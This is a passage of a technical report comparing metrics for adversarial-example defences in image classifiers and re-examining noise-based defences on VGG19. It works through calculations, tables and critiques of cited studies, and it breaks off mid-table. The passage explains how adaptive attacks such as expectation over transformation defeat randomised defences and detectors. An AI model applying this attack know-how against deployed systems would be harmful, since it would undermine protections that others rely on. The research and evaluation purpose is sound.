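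Some evidence indicates that a defence can raise accuracy on clean images. In *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested input-altering defences on ImageNet photographs, including those the base model gets wrong. The base model labelled 69.5% of clean images correctly, while a defence that combines one smoothed and two slightly rotated versions of each photograph reached 75%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because all their clean accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of only a few hundred images. With the filter of Potdevin and colleagues, the same defence could have scored at most 1, and any image it newly got wrong would have lowered its score with no gains to offset the loss.

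The filter most disadvantages defences that retrain the model. Suppose a retrained network also labels 35,104 of the 50,000 photographs correctly, but 2,000 of these are ones that VGG19 got wrong. Its overall accuracy is the same as the base model's, but its quality is 33,104/35,104, or 0.94. Potdevin and colleagues avoided this unfairness by leaving out retraining defences, since they wanted defences that are easy to add to a model already in use. But it would affect anyone who used their test set and measures to compare adversarial training with added noise.

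Absolute accuracy is also hard to infer from quality scores measured on different base models. A defence with a quality of 0.98 has an accuracy of at least 68.8% on VGG19, but at least 88.2% on a model that starts at 90%. This is easy to fix by running h+d on the discarded images too and reporting its accuracy on the whole set next to its quality.

### When an attack fails

When an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, that image is missing from A_h(S) and does not affect efficacy. In the experiment with VGG19, the saliency map attack failed on 596 of the 35,104 images and the fast gradient sign method failed on 4, while the basic iterative method and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all of them.

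When measuring quality alongside each attack, Potdevin and colleagues also left out the clean versions of images that the attack could not use. A defence's measured quality can therefore vary by attack, although the formula for quality contains no attacker, and they can report its worst value across attacks. The difference is small, since a quality of 0.98 on the 34,508 images that the saliency map attack could use corresponds to between 0.963 and 0.980 on the full filtered set. The full-set value is probably near the upper end, because images that are hard to attack are likely to be easy to classify.

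Efficacy counts only images that fooled the base model, so a defence can't score well just because an attack rarely works. But the efficacy scores for two attacks may then be based on very different numbers of images. Suppose one attack fools the base model h on 100 of 1,000 images and the defended model corrects 50 of them, while another fools h on all 1,000 and the defended model corrects 600. Efficacy is 0.5 against the weaker attack and 0.6 against the stronger one, although the weaker attack leaves 50 images mislabelled and the stronger one leaves 400. Papers should report the number of adversarial examples behind each efficacy score, as Potdevin and colleagues do for their attacks.

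Efficacy also measures a defence against one attack at a time, but a real attacker can try several. Suppose a defended model mislabels images 1 to 20 out of 100 under one attack and images 21 to 40 under another. Its efficacy is 0.8 against each attack, so its worst efficacy is also 0.8, but an attacker who tries both on every image succeeds on 40 of the 100. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends finding the most successful attack for each image separately before averaging. It adds that, in practice, the result is often very close to that of the single most successful attack, so evaluators should usually expect a smaller gap than the one in this example.

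### Efficacy, robust accuracy, attack success and detection

Other evaluations report robust accuracy, attack success rates or detection rates, all of which differ from efficacy. To compare these measures using the same counts, suppose that a test set has 1,000 images and the base model labels 700 of them correctly. The defended model labels 686 of those 700 correctly, along with 30 of the other 300. A targeted attack against the base model succeeds on 650 of the 700 images.

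Suppose the defended model can also reject an image, and a rejection counts as "not correct". Given the 650 adversarial examples, the model assigns the true label to 520, the attacker's label to 65 and another wrong label to 39, and it rejects 26.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 686 / 700 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy of h+d on all clean images | (686 + 30) / 1,000 | 0.716 |
| Efficacy | 520 / 650 | 0.80 |
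| Attack success rate (attacker's label only) | 65 / 650 | 0.10 |
| Attack success rate (any wrong label) | (65 + 39) / 650 | 0.16 |
| Detection rate | 26 / 650 | 0.04 |
| Robust accuracy | (520 + 50 + 30) / 1,000 | at most 0.60 |

The defended model labels only 80% of the images correctly, though a reader might infer 90% from its attack success rate of 0.10. The remaining 10% consists of 39 images that received some other wrong label and 26 that the model rejected. Wei and colleagues measured both kinds of error on an undefended ImageNet network, using the first 100 images that it labelled correctly. One of their targeted attacks aimed for the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. It never produced that label, so its success rate was 0, but the network mislabelled 91% of the images. A defended model with the same results would have an efficacy of at most 0.09 at an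 attack success rate of 0. This problem doesn't arise in the experiment by Potdevin and colleagues, because all six of their attacks are untargeted. For an untargeted attack on a model without a reject option, the attack success rate is exactly one minus the efficacy on the same examples.

Robust accuracy covers all 1,000 images. The 600 in the table consist of the 520 that the defended model labels correctly after the attack, the 50 for which the attack found no adversarial example, and the 30 that the attacker never tried because the base model already got them wrong. (This assumes that the 14 clean images that the base model labels correctly but h+d mislabels are among the 104 that h+d mislabels after the attack.) The figure is only an upper bound because robust accuracy allows every alteration within the stated limit, including those designed against h+d, whereas the examples used to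 measure efficacy target h alone.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues connect accuracy under attack with the attack success rate in a short formula:

adversarial accuracy = standard accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Standard accuracy is the accuracy on clean images. The formula holds only if the success rate is measured on the images that the attacked model labels correctly when they are clean. Here the defended model labels 716 clean images correctly and still labels 600 of them correctly after the attack. The success rate is therefore 116/716, or 0.162, and 0.716 × 0.838 gives 0.60 again. Multiplying quality by efficacy instead gives 0.78, which has no useful meaning because efficacy isn't a share of the images that the defended model labels correctly when clean.

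*Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) also counts success only on images that the defended model labels correctly when clean. Its defence can return a special label for "adversarial", and the paper treats this label as a correct answer to an altered image. Under this rule, the attacker in the example succeeds on 90 of 716 images, a rate of 0.126, and accuracy under attack rises to 0.626. So the same attack on the same model can have a success rate of 0.10, 0.126, 0.16 or 0.162, depending on which images an author counts and what they call a success.

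The treatment of rejections matters most for a defence that mainly rejects inputs. Wei and colleagues define the defence success rate as the sum of two rates. The prevention success rate, which is the same as efficacy, is the share of adversarial examples that the defended model labels correctly. The detection success rate is the share that it flags but cannot correct. In the example, the prevention rate is 0.80 and the detection rate is 0.04, so the defence success rate is 0.84.

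Under the same split, the detector of Grosse and colleagues has an efficacy of only about 0.0075 against an attacker unaware of the defence (half of the 1.5% of adversarial digits that it didn't flag), although its defence success rate is over 0.99. The mean blur, which flags nothing, has an efficacy of about 0.80 against a similar attacker.

Which number is fairer depends on the use. Wei and colleagues argue that only flagging adversarial examples may not suit a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis, where the system has to keep working during an attack, while a photo service could refuse the upload. For detectors, it seems best to report correct labels and rejections separately, on both clean and adversarial images, because a single efficacy score would treat a refusal and a successful attack as equally bad.

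### Other meanings of the two words

Few authors use "quality" and "efficacy" as defined here, and the words often mean something else. Carlini and Wagner compare the "efficacy" of ten detectors, loosely meaning how well they work. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tune an attack until it reaches a chosen "efficacy" threshold, so in their paper high efficacy is good for the attacker. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the word to metrics, and examines whether measures of how much an image has changed can predict whether a detector will catch it. Eight of its twelve measures are "image quality" metrics, which compare the altered image with the original and do not measure a classifier's accuracy.

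Kotyan and Vargas propose a "dual quality assessment", which tests a model's robustness with one attack limited by L0 and another limited by L-infinity. They also use "adversarial accuracy" for the share of attacks that succeed, so when they report 85% for a network after changes to ten pixels, they mean that the attack fooled the network on 85% of the images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same phrase for the share of all images that the network still labels correctly after the attack.

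## Four noise defences measured on ImageNet

Potdevin and colleagues used quality and efficacy to compare four defences that add random noise to a trained network, and were surprised that the simplest did best. Their efficacy scores measure how well noise undoes an attack on the undefended network, VGG19, so they don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who anticipated the noise.

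### L1, L+, L* and RPENN

The idea behind L1 and L* comes from *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014). Gu and Rigazio suspected that adversarial images sit in small "blind spots" of a network, so a little random noise might move them out. They tested this on small MNIST networks by averaging the predictions from 20 noisy runs. On a convolutional network, adding noise to the input and the inner layers recovered more than 35% of adversarial digits while slightly reducing clean accuracy. They concluded that the blind spots were fairly large and that noise alone would not be enough.

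Gu and Rigazio published no code, and their paper doesn't specify where in a layer the noise goes. Potdevin and colleagues chose to add it to the weights, and they ran the network once per image instead of averaging 20 runs. Three of their defences draw every piece of noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

- L1 adds noise to each of the image's 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and then runs VGG19 as usual.
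- L+, their own addition, leaves the image alone and adds noise to every weight.
- L* adds noise to both the image and the weights, with the same σ.

The fourth defence, also their own, is called Randomly Perturbed Ensemble Neural Networks, or RPENN. It makes m copies of the network and replaces each weight w in each copy with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean w and standard deviation λ·|w|. It then runs the image through all m copies and returns the label with the most votes. The noise is proportional to the weight's magnitude. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 typically changes by 0.05 and a weight of 0.01 by 0.001. L+ with σ = 0.01 would change both by about 0.01, which is 2% of the larger weight but 100% of the smaller one.

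L* turned out to be almost the same defence as L+, because it uses one σ for both the image and the weights, which are on very different scales. VGG19 takes pixel values that span 255 brightness levels, but Potdevin and colleagues chose values of σ below 0.001 for the weights, so the noise on the image is less than a thousandth of one brightness level. They attribute the similar results to the shared σ, and expect a version with two separate settings to behave differently. The experiment therefore can't show whether noise on both the image and the weights is better than noise on one of them.

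A difference in units probably also explains why Potdevin and colleagues got poor results at first, when they used Gu and Rigazio's values of σ, from 0.01 to 0.5. Gu and Rigazio measured brightness from 0 to 1. On VGG19's scale, a σ of 0.5 is 0.2% of the brightness range, so for L1 the noise was far weaker than in the original experiment.

### Attacks, settings and random seeds

The test images were the 35,104 ImageNet validation photographs that VGG19 labels correctly after cropping. Potdevin and colleagues chose VGG19 partly because it had the most weights of any network in the software library they used, and they wanted to know whether noise on the weights would work in a network of realistic size. They made the adversarial examples with Foolbox 1.6.1, a collection of ready-made attacks, and left the six they used at their default settings. They report that DeepFool failed on nine photographs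 and L-BFGS on none.

Those defaults strongly affect the results. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) explain in *Foolbox* that each attack adjusts its own settings to find the smallest change that alters the label. This is sensible for measuring how close the nearest adversarial example is, but it also means that many of the test images lie just on the wrong side of a boundary, where noise is most likely to push them back.

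For L1, Potdevin and colleagues tried 50 evenly spaced values of σ from 0.01 to 10. For L+ and L* they tried 50 values from 0.0001 to 0.1, each a fixed multiple of the one before. For RPENN they combined 25 values of λ, from 0.01 to 0.49, with seven values of m: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127. All are odd, which makes ties less likely. They had found in a brief earlier search that quality dropped below 50% when λ exceeded 0.5.

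Because the noise is random, every score is an estimate. For L1, L+ and L*, Potdevin and colleagues averaged the scores from ten random seeds. For RPENN, they ran each measurement 10/m times, rounded up, where m is the number of copies in the ensemble. That meant ten runs for a single copy, four for an ensemble of three, two for an ensemble of seven, and one for anything larger. They argue that one run is enough for a large ensemble because its copies correct one another.

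The tables in Nowotka's slides provide a rough check on this. They list quality separately for each attack, but the basic iterative method, the Carlini–Wagner attack and L-BFGS all succeeded on the same 35,104 photographs. Any difference between their three quality scores is therefore due to the random seeds. At λ = 0.33, a single copy scored 0.80, 0.77 and 0.77. With 127 copies, all three scores were 0.91. The single run seems to be enough for large ensembles, but for single copies at high noise, a difference of two or three points means little.

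### Too little noise and too much

The table shows RPENN's scores with 127 copies, except in the saliency map column, which uses 63, the largest ensemble Nowotka reports for that attack.

| λ | Quality | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Saliency map | Carlini–Wagner | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
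| 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

At λ = 0.03, quality rounds to 1.00, and an evaluator who had tried only the basic iterative method would report an efficacy of 0.95. Against L-BFGS, efficacy at the same setting is 0.032. Raising λ to 0.17 lowers quality by about three points and efficacy against the basic iterative method to 0.90, but raises efficacy to 0.85 against Carlini–Wagner and 0.56 against L-BFGS. No single noise level is best against every attack. Efficacy peaks at about λ = 0.03 against the basic iterative method, around 0.1 against DeepFool and around 0.2 against Carlini–Wagner, while against L-BFGS it is highest at the largest λ in the table.

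The linear classifier from the beginning of this report, which separates 7s from 3s, shows why the best amount of noise depends on the attack. Noise of typical size 0.1 per pixel often corrected the altered image that scored −0.01, but was too small for the one that scored −0.568. Noise ten times larger, with pixels allowed to leave their normal range, corrects the second image in about 16% of draws, but it also makes the classifier label the clean 7, which scores +1.0, a "3" in about 4% of draws. The noise has to be large enough to undo the attacker's overshoot, which is how far the altered image lies past the boundary, but small enough to keep clean images on the correct side.

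Clean images tolerate a lot of random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise must typically be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change before it alters the label, where d is the number of values in the image and size is measured by L2 distance. This is because random noise spreads over all d directions, and only its component towards the boundary can change the label. For VGG19's images, d is 150,528, so √d is about 388. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found a similar tolerance in experiments, where random changes five times the size of the smallest successful attack typically caused errors on fewer than 5% of images.

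The boundary near the basic iterative examples is presumably curved, so that most directions lead out of the region with the wrong label. A flat boundary doesn't explain the high efficacies, because noise is as likely to lower the linear classifier's total as to raise it. However much noise the defender adds, an altered image returns to the correct side in at most half of the draws. Small noise on the weights should behave in roughly the same way, yet a single RPENN copy with λ = 0.03 corrected 72% of the basic iterative examples.

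Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) offer evidence for this in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. They found that the network's confidence changes more steeply around adversarial examples close to the original image than around clean images, and that the slope also changes faster. The same noise can therefore change the label the network gives an adversarial image without changing the label it gives a clean one. In their tests on a different ImageNet network, with 76% accuracy on clean images, altering the input raised accuracy from 0% to about 70% against attacks that keep the change small. Random noise, image compression and a reduced number of colours all worked best at about the same L2 distance from the input, so the kind of noise mattered less than its size.

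With too much noise, the network can no longer recognise images reliably. At λ = 0.49, a single RPENN copy has a quality of 0.55 and an efficacy of 0.39 against fast gradient sign. The useful range for noise on the weights can also be very narrow. Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise of the same size to all the weights of a CIFAR-10 network trained without it. At σ = 0.01 the network was no more robust than before, and at σ = 0.02 its predictions were no better than chance. Potdevin and colleagues found a useful range for L+ on VGG19, peaking at around σ = 0.003, so the right setting for one network may be useless or harmful for another.

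### Which attacks resist noise

Potdevin and colleagues rank L-BFGS as the strongest attack, Carlini–Wagner second and the basic iterative method as the weakest. Nowotka's tables only partly support this ranking. With 127 copies, RPENN's efficacy was lower against fast gradient sign than against Carlini–Wagner at every noise level in the tables. It is odd that fast gradient sign, a crude one-step attack that Carlini and Wagner accept only as a first check, was harder to defend against than both Carlini–Wagner and the basic iterative method.

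This is probably because a careful attack stops closer to the boundary. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which documents a slightly later version, describes how the attacks search by default. Fast gradient sign tries up to a thousand step sizes, about a quarter of a brightness level apart, and stops at the first that changes the label. A quarter of a level on all 150,528 values is a considerable L2 distance, so the result can lie well past the boundary. The basic iterative method refines its step size with a binary search and ends up much nearer the boundary. Its examples are harder to see, which makes them better by the attacker's usual standard, but they are also easier for noise to undo.

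The defaults may also have made L-BFGS look stronger. The attack always needs a target label, even when the user asks only for a misclassification. Rauber and colleagues write that Foolbox then uses the label produced by a simpler gradient attack, which is presumably a nearby one, but according to the later documentation, Foolbox picks a target at random from all the other classes. If version 1.6.1 already did this, L-BFGS was in effect a targeted attack compared with untargeted ones. It often had to get a photograph classified as something quite unlike its subject, which takes a larger change. Potdevin and colleagues could have tested this by giving the Carlini–Wagner attack random targets as well.

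### When voting helps and when it hurts

RPENN's copies are independent draws, so for a given image each one has the same probability p of returning the correct label. Suppose p is 0.7 and all the incorrect copies return the same wrong label. Seven copies then produce a correct majority 87% of the time, compared with 13% if p is 0.3. As the number of copies m grows, the vote becomes almost certain to return the most common label among the copies, whether or not it is correct.

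Both effects are visible in RPENN's efficacy against fast gradient sign, from Nowotka's tables:

| λ | 1 copy | 7 copies | 127 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

At λ = 0.01 the copies hardly differ from VGG19, which gets all of these images wrong. When a copy occasionally gives the right answer, the others outvote it. A larger ensemble is therefore not always safer, since here it uses 127 times the computation and corrects about a quarter as many images. At λ = 0.17 most copies are right on most images, and voting removes more than half of the remaining errors.

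An ensemble's efficacy depends on the value of p for each image, so the average over all images can be misleading. Against Carlini–Wagner at λ = 0.01, a single copy is right on 43% of images, but 127 copies voting together are right on 48%. This can happen if p is slightly above one half on many images and close to zero on many others, or if the wrong votes are split between several labels, since the correct label can then win with fewer than half of the votes. The efficacy of a large ensemble is close to the share of images on which the correct label is the most common answer. For the basic iterative method at λ = 0.03, that share is about 95%, though a single copy is right 72% of the time.

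Voting also protects quality, because even noisy copies classify most clean images correctly. At λ = 0.17, quality rises from about 0.93 with one copy to 0.97 with 127. An ensemble can therefore use more noise than a single copy at the same quality, which accounts for much of its advantage against attacks that only heavy noise can undo.

### Choosing the settings and a winner

Every defence lost some quality at its highest efficacy. Potdevin and colleagues report the quality at that peak, averaged across the six attacks. They also picked two settings for each defence, requiring quality to stay above 0.99 or 0.98 for every attack. Among the settings that qualified, they looked for a high worst-case efficacy, meaning the lowest efficacy against any of the six attacks.

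| Defence | Quality at peak efficacy | Setting for quality above 0.99 | Setting for quality above 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 94% ± 2 | σ = 2.46 | σ = 4.09 |
| L+ and L* | 91% ± 5 | σ = 0.000471 | σ = 0.000829 |
| RPENN, one copy | 93% ± 3 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.05 |
| RPENN, ensemble | 96% ± 3 | λ = 0.05, m = 7 | λ = 0.11, m = 63 |

The worst-case efficacies at these settings are low. In Nowotka's tables, RPENN's worst-case efficacy is 0.051 for a single copy and 0.09 for the ensemble with the 0.99 quality floor, and 0.11 and 0.36 with the 0.98 floor. The worst case is always L-BFGS. Against the other five attacks, the ensemble's efficacy ranges from 0.53 to 0.88 with the 0.99 floor and from 0.80 to 0.92 with the 0.98 floor. Lowering the floor by 0.01 quadruples the ensemble's worst-case efficacy, but the ensemble still fails on nearly two thirds of the L-BFGS examples.

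The settings therefore also depended largely on a single attack, L-BFGS. RPENN's efficacy against it rises with λ over almost the whole range, so following the rule means adding nearly as much noise as the floor allows. That is reasonable for a user who expects attacks like L-BFGS, but a user concerned only with attacks like the basic iterative method would do better with a large ensemble at λ = 0.03, which has both higher quality and higher efficacy against that attack.

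Potdevin and colleagues judged L1 the best defence overall, though they had expected noise on the weights, or an ensemble, to do better. They reported that only RPENN with a large ensemble matched L1 on quality and efficacy, but it was slower and let more examples fool many installations at once. RPENN with one copy generally matched or beat L+ and L*, which suggests that noise in proportion to each weight is better than equal noise for all weights.

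The ranking is a judgement based on several graphs, with no combined score. L1's quality and efficacy appear only as curves, so the size of its lead is hard to state. RPENN was also tested with an ensemble, while L1 was not. At λ = 0.17, voting raised RPENN's efficacy against Carlini–Wagner from 0.73 to 0.85, and Gu and Rigazio's original version of L1 averaged 20 runs. An L1 that votes over several noisy copies of the image might well have beaten every other defence tested, though it would have lost much of its speed advantage.

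### One example against many installations

Efficacy doesn't measure whether a defence fails on the same images on every device. Suppose a company installs a defended model on many phones, each with its own random seed, and the efficacy is 0.8. Every adversarial example might fool a fifth of the phones, or a fifth of the examples might fool every phone and the rest fool none. The second pattern, which always occurs when a defence has no randomness, is much better for an attacker who wants to send one picture to everybody.

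Potdevin and colleagues therefore add a third measure, which they call robustness. For n installations and a fraction q, it is the share of adversarial examples that at least q·n (rounded down) of the installations misclassify "as intended". A low value is good for the defence, despite the name. They used 128 installations, set q to 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 0.99 and 1, and also plotted the measure for smaller n. With the noisier RPENN ensemble, they ran out of time and stopped at 64 installations.

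The share of examples that fooled most or all installations fell clearly as n grew. It did not always approach zero, so some adversarial images seem to be nearly immune to the noise. Lowering the quality floor from 0.99 to 0.98 generally helped only slightly. Potdevin and colleagues thought the extra noise was worthwhile only against L-BFGS, or for a user who cares about examples that fool half of the installations or fewer.

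Part of the fall follows from the definition. With n = 2 and q = 0.99, q·n is 1.98, which rounds down to 1, so an example counts if it fools one of the two installations. With n = 128, it has to fool 126. At q = 1, it has to fool every installation, which gets harder with each one added, whatever the defence. An example that fools any given installation with probability 0.9 fools both of two installations 81% of the time, but fools all 128 only about once in 700,000 trials. The values at q = 0.5 and q = 0.8 are more informative for large n, because they settle at the share of examples that fool at least a fraction q of all possible installations.

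The phrase "as intended" is also unclear. The formula compares each installation's label with the attacker's target label, but all six attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label would have satisfied the attacker. Perhaps the measure uses the wrong label that VGG19 gave. Suppose that 60 of 128 installations correctly label a picture "husky", 50 give VGG19's wrong label, "malamute", and 18 label it "wolf". At q = 0.5, an example has to fool 64 installations. This one fools 68 if any wrong label counts, but only 50 if the label has to be "malamute", in which case it is classed as harmless. The paper's informal definition counts every misclassification, so if the experiment used VGG19's label, the graphs make the defences look better than they would under that definition.

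Under this measure, each example is also tried only once per installation. Potdevin and colleagues describe all four defences as drawing their noise after reading the input, so the same phone may label the same picture differently the next time. If a picture fools the phone with probability 0.2 on each attempt, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 0.89 probability of succeeding at least once. To prevent this, an installation would have to reuse the same noise or limit repeated attempts.

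### The cost of running the defences

Potdevin and colleagues call a defence efficient if it adds only a constant overhead in time and memory. All four defences meet this definition, but it is lenient, because an ensemble of 127 copies qualifies even though it runs the network 127 times per image. They did not measure running times in detail. L1 clearly needs the least computation, because it adds only one random number to each value in the image, while L+ and L* need one for every weight. They found RPENN slower but tolerable with small and medium ensembles, and Nowotka considers its overhead a problem for phones and embedded devices.

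## Efficacy against an attacker who knows the defence

Potdevin and colleagues obtained all the efficacy scores for the four noise defences by making adversarial examples against the undefended VGG19 and showing them unchanged to the defended models. This is Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge test. A defence can score well on it and still give no protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

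### The attacker in the 2019 experiment

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (February 2019), Carlini and eight co-authors wrote that nothing justifies studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They considered resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect resistance to any other. Carlini and Wagner had tested defences against unaware attackers in 2017 only to show that some failed even then. According to the 2019 paper, they regretted not making this purpose explicit and asked researchers to stop citing their study to justify such tests.

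The guidance also warns against running even state-of-the-art attacks with their default settings. People tuned those settings on older models, so the attacks may work badly on a new defence. This warning applies to the VGG19 experiment, although the default settings there almost always fooled the undefended network. Nobody had adjusted them to produce images that would survive noise.

The experiment has some merit, since Potdevin and colleagues keep only the random seeds secret from the attacker. Under the 2019 guidance, a defence can rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The guidance gives randomness drawn afresh for each input as an example. Potdevin and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the networks, data and attacks they chose, and warn that black-box attacks or attacks that don't use gradients might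 succeed. At the end of his talk, Nowotka answered "Not really" to his own question of whether they had a truly robust network.

The threat model is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it. In Nowotka's slides, the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence and the six attacks are listed as adaptive adversaries, although all six target VGG19 alone. The paper states that its methodology conforms with Carlini and Wagner's suggestions, but one of those was to show that an attacker who knows the defence can't evade it. The efficacy scores are valid for a weaker attacker than the one the paper describes.

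### Swapping in another network

Even a deliberately useless defence can score well on efficacy. Suppose d replaces the base model h with g, a second network with the same design and training data but different starting weights. An attacker who can read g's weights can fool it as easily as h. But efficacy is measured only on images made to fool h, so if 30% of them also fool g, the defence has an efficacy of 0.7.

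Such a score would not be unusual. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. The swap would then have an efficacy above 0.5. Its quality would also be fairly high, because two networks of equal accuracy classify mostly the same images correctly. The swap would therefore score well on both measures even though the owner had gained nothing.

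The swap would probably look best against attacks that make the smallest changes, since high-confidence examples transfer better. The transfer test that Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2016 would therefore reveal its weakness. On networks like their MNIST pair, the swap's efficacy would have dropped to almost zero.

One published defence compresses each image before classifying it. Its designers showed that images made to fool the base classifier no longer did so after compression, and they claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who may change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression step and the classifier together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed for an undefended model.

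### Why noise undoes a minimal change

Noise defences do more than a swap, but a simple calculation shows that much of their efficacy can come from how little the attacker changed. Suppose the boundary between the right and the wrong label is flat near an altered image x′, which lies a distance δ past it. The defence adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, as L1 does. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. That part is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has, so

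chance that x′ gets its right label back = Φ(−δ/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Distance past the boundary, δ/σ | Chance of return |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

Since Φ(0) is one half, the chance is below one half for any image past the boundary, and close to one half if the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. A defence could therefore have an efficacy of nearly 0.5 just because the attacker did not account for noise.

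An attacker who knows the defence may need only a slightly larger change to make it much less effective. In the linear classifier that separates 7s from 3s, shifting every pixel of the clean 7 by 0.064 takes it just past the boundary, and noise with σ = 0.1 moves it back nearly half the time. To keep the wrong label in 95% of draws, the attacker must move the image a distance δ = 1.645σ past the boundary, which takes a shift of 0.070 per pixel. This 9% increase reduces the defence's efficacy from almost 0.5 to 0.05.

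A flat boundary can't explain the ImageNet scores above one half. In the tests by Potdevin and colleagues, even L1, with a single run per image, did about as well as ensembles that corrected over 80% of the examples from most attacks. A convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, can't explain such scores either. If the images with the right label form a convex region, a flat surface separates that region from x′, so the same limit of one half applies.

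An efficacy above one half means that many of the altered images sit in small pockets of wrong labels, partly surrounded by the region with the right label. The efficacy also gives a minimum for the fraction of images in such pockets. If a fraction f of the altered images return to the right label in more than half of the noise draws, the efficacy E is at most f + (1 − f)/2, so f is at least 2E − 1. An efficacy of 0.8 from a single noisy run means that at least 60% of the images are in such pockets.

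Tests on fixed adversarial examples show where minimal attacks stop, but not how far an informed attacker would have to go. An attacker who expects noise will look for a place where most of the surrounding images also get the wrong label. Beyond the small pocket where a minimal attack stops, there may be a much larger region of wrong labels, still close enough to the original image that nobody would notice the change.

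Tramèr and colleagues attacked a detector that adds noise to an image and flags it if the logits change too much. Its designers relied on the observation that adversarial examples are less stable under noise than clean images, and claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues called it a common misconception that all adversarial examples share the peculiarities of those made by standard attacks. They altered images so that their logits resembled those of a clean image from another class and were also stable under noise. The classifier mislabelled all of these images, and the detector flagged none of them.

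### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who doesn't know the seeds can still know the noise distribution and look for an image that fools the network on average over it. The usual method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to make images and objects that stay adversarial when a camera sees them from different angles. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists added Gaussian noise among the transformations in the original experiments. L1 uses this kind of randomness, so a suitable attack was available two years before the ImageNet experiment.

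Against L1, the attacker would proceed as follows:

1. Make n copies of the current altered image and add fresh noise to each.
2. Run all the copies through VGG19 and compute the gradient of the attacker's loss for each one.
3. Average the n gradients and take one small step in the resulting direction.
4. Repeat with new noise until the image fools most new draws.

In symbols, if f_r is the network with random choices r and L is the attacker's loss, the attacker estimates the gradient of the expected loss:

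∇ E[L(f_r(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ L(f_rᵢ(x)), summed over n independent draws r₁, …, rₙ

Averaging the gradients from many random draws works better than using a single gradient because the random parts tend to cancel. With n draws, their typical size falls in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold. The attacker generates all these draws and doesn't need the defender's random seeds.

The defender gains little from having an enormous number of possible random draws. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that an image that fools the defence under a moderate number of draws often fools it under new ones too, and the 2017 attack on dropout had already worked this way. The paper also recommends that evaluators first fix the randomness at one value and confirm that the attack succeeds, because a failure there indicates a faulty attack. They can then bring the randomness back gradually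 and watch the success rate fall.

An attack on RPENN needs a small adjustment, because a majority vote has no useful gradient. The attacker could average the copies' output probabilities and attack that average. Tramèr and colleagues did this to EMPIR, a defence in which three networks with different numerical precision vote on the label. The average is an imperfect substitute for the vote, because two networks can outvote a third that strongly disagrees. The attack still reduced EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%, whereas its designers had reported 13.5% against changes more than three times as large.

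### Re-evaluations in 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined defences that seem strong because they spoil the gradients attackers rely on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways this happens. Some defences include a step for which gradients don't exist or are wrong, some make the gradients random, and some run so many stages in a row that the gradients vanish or explode. Noise defences belong to the random group, and EOT is the standard attack on them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

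Designers responded by testing their defences against informed attackers. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no papers did so in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet they circumvented all thirteen defences they examined in 2020, using well-known tools. Most of the designers had run adaptive attacks, but had done so poorly.

Two of the thirteen defences closely resemble the noise defences on VGG19. Mixup inference blends each image with other randomly chosen images and averages the network's logits over the blends. ME-Net randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

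| Defence | Earlier attack | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% for its base model |
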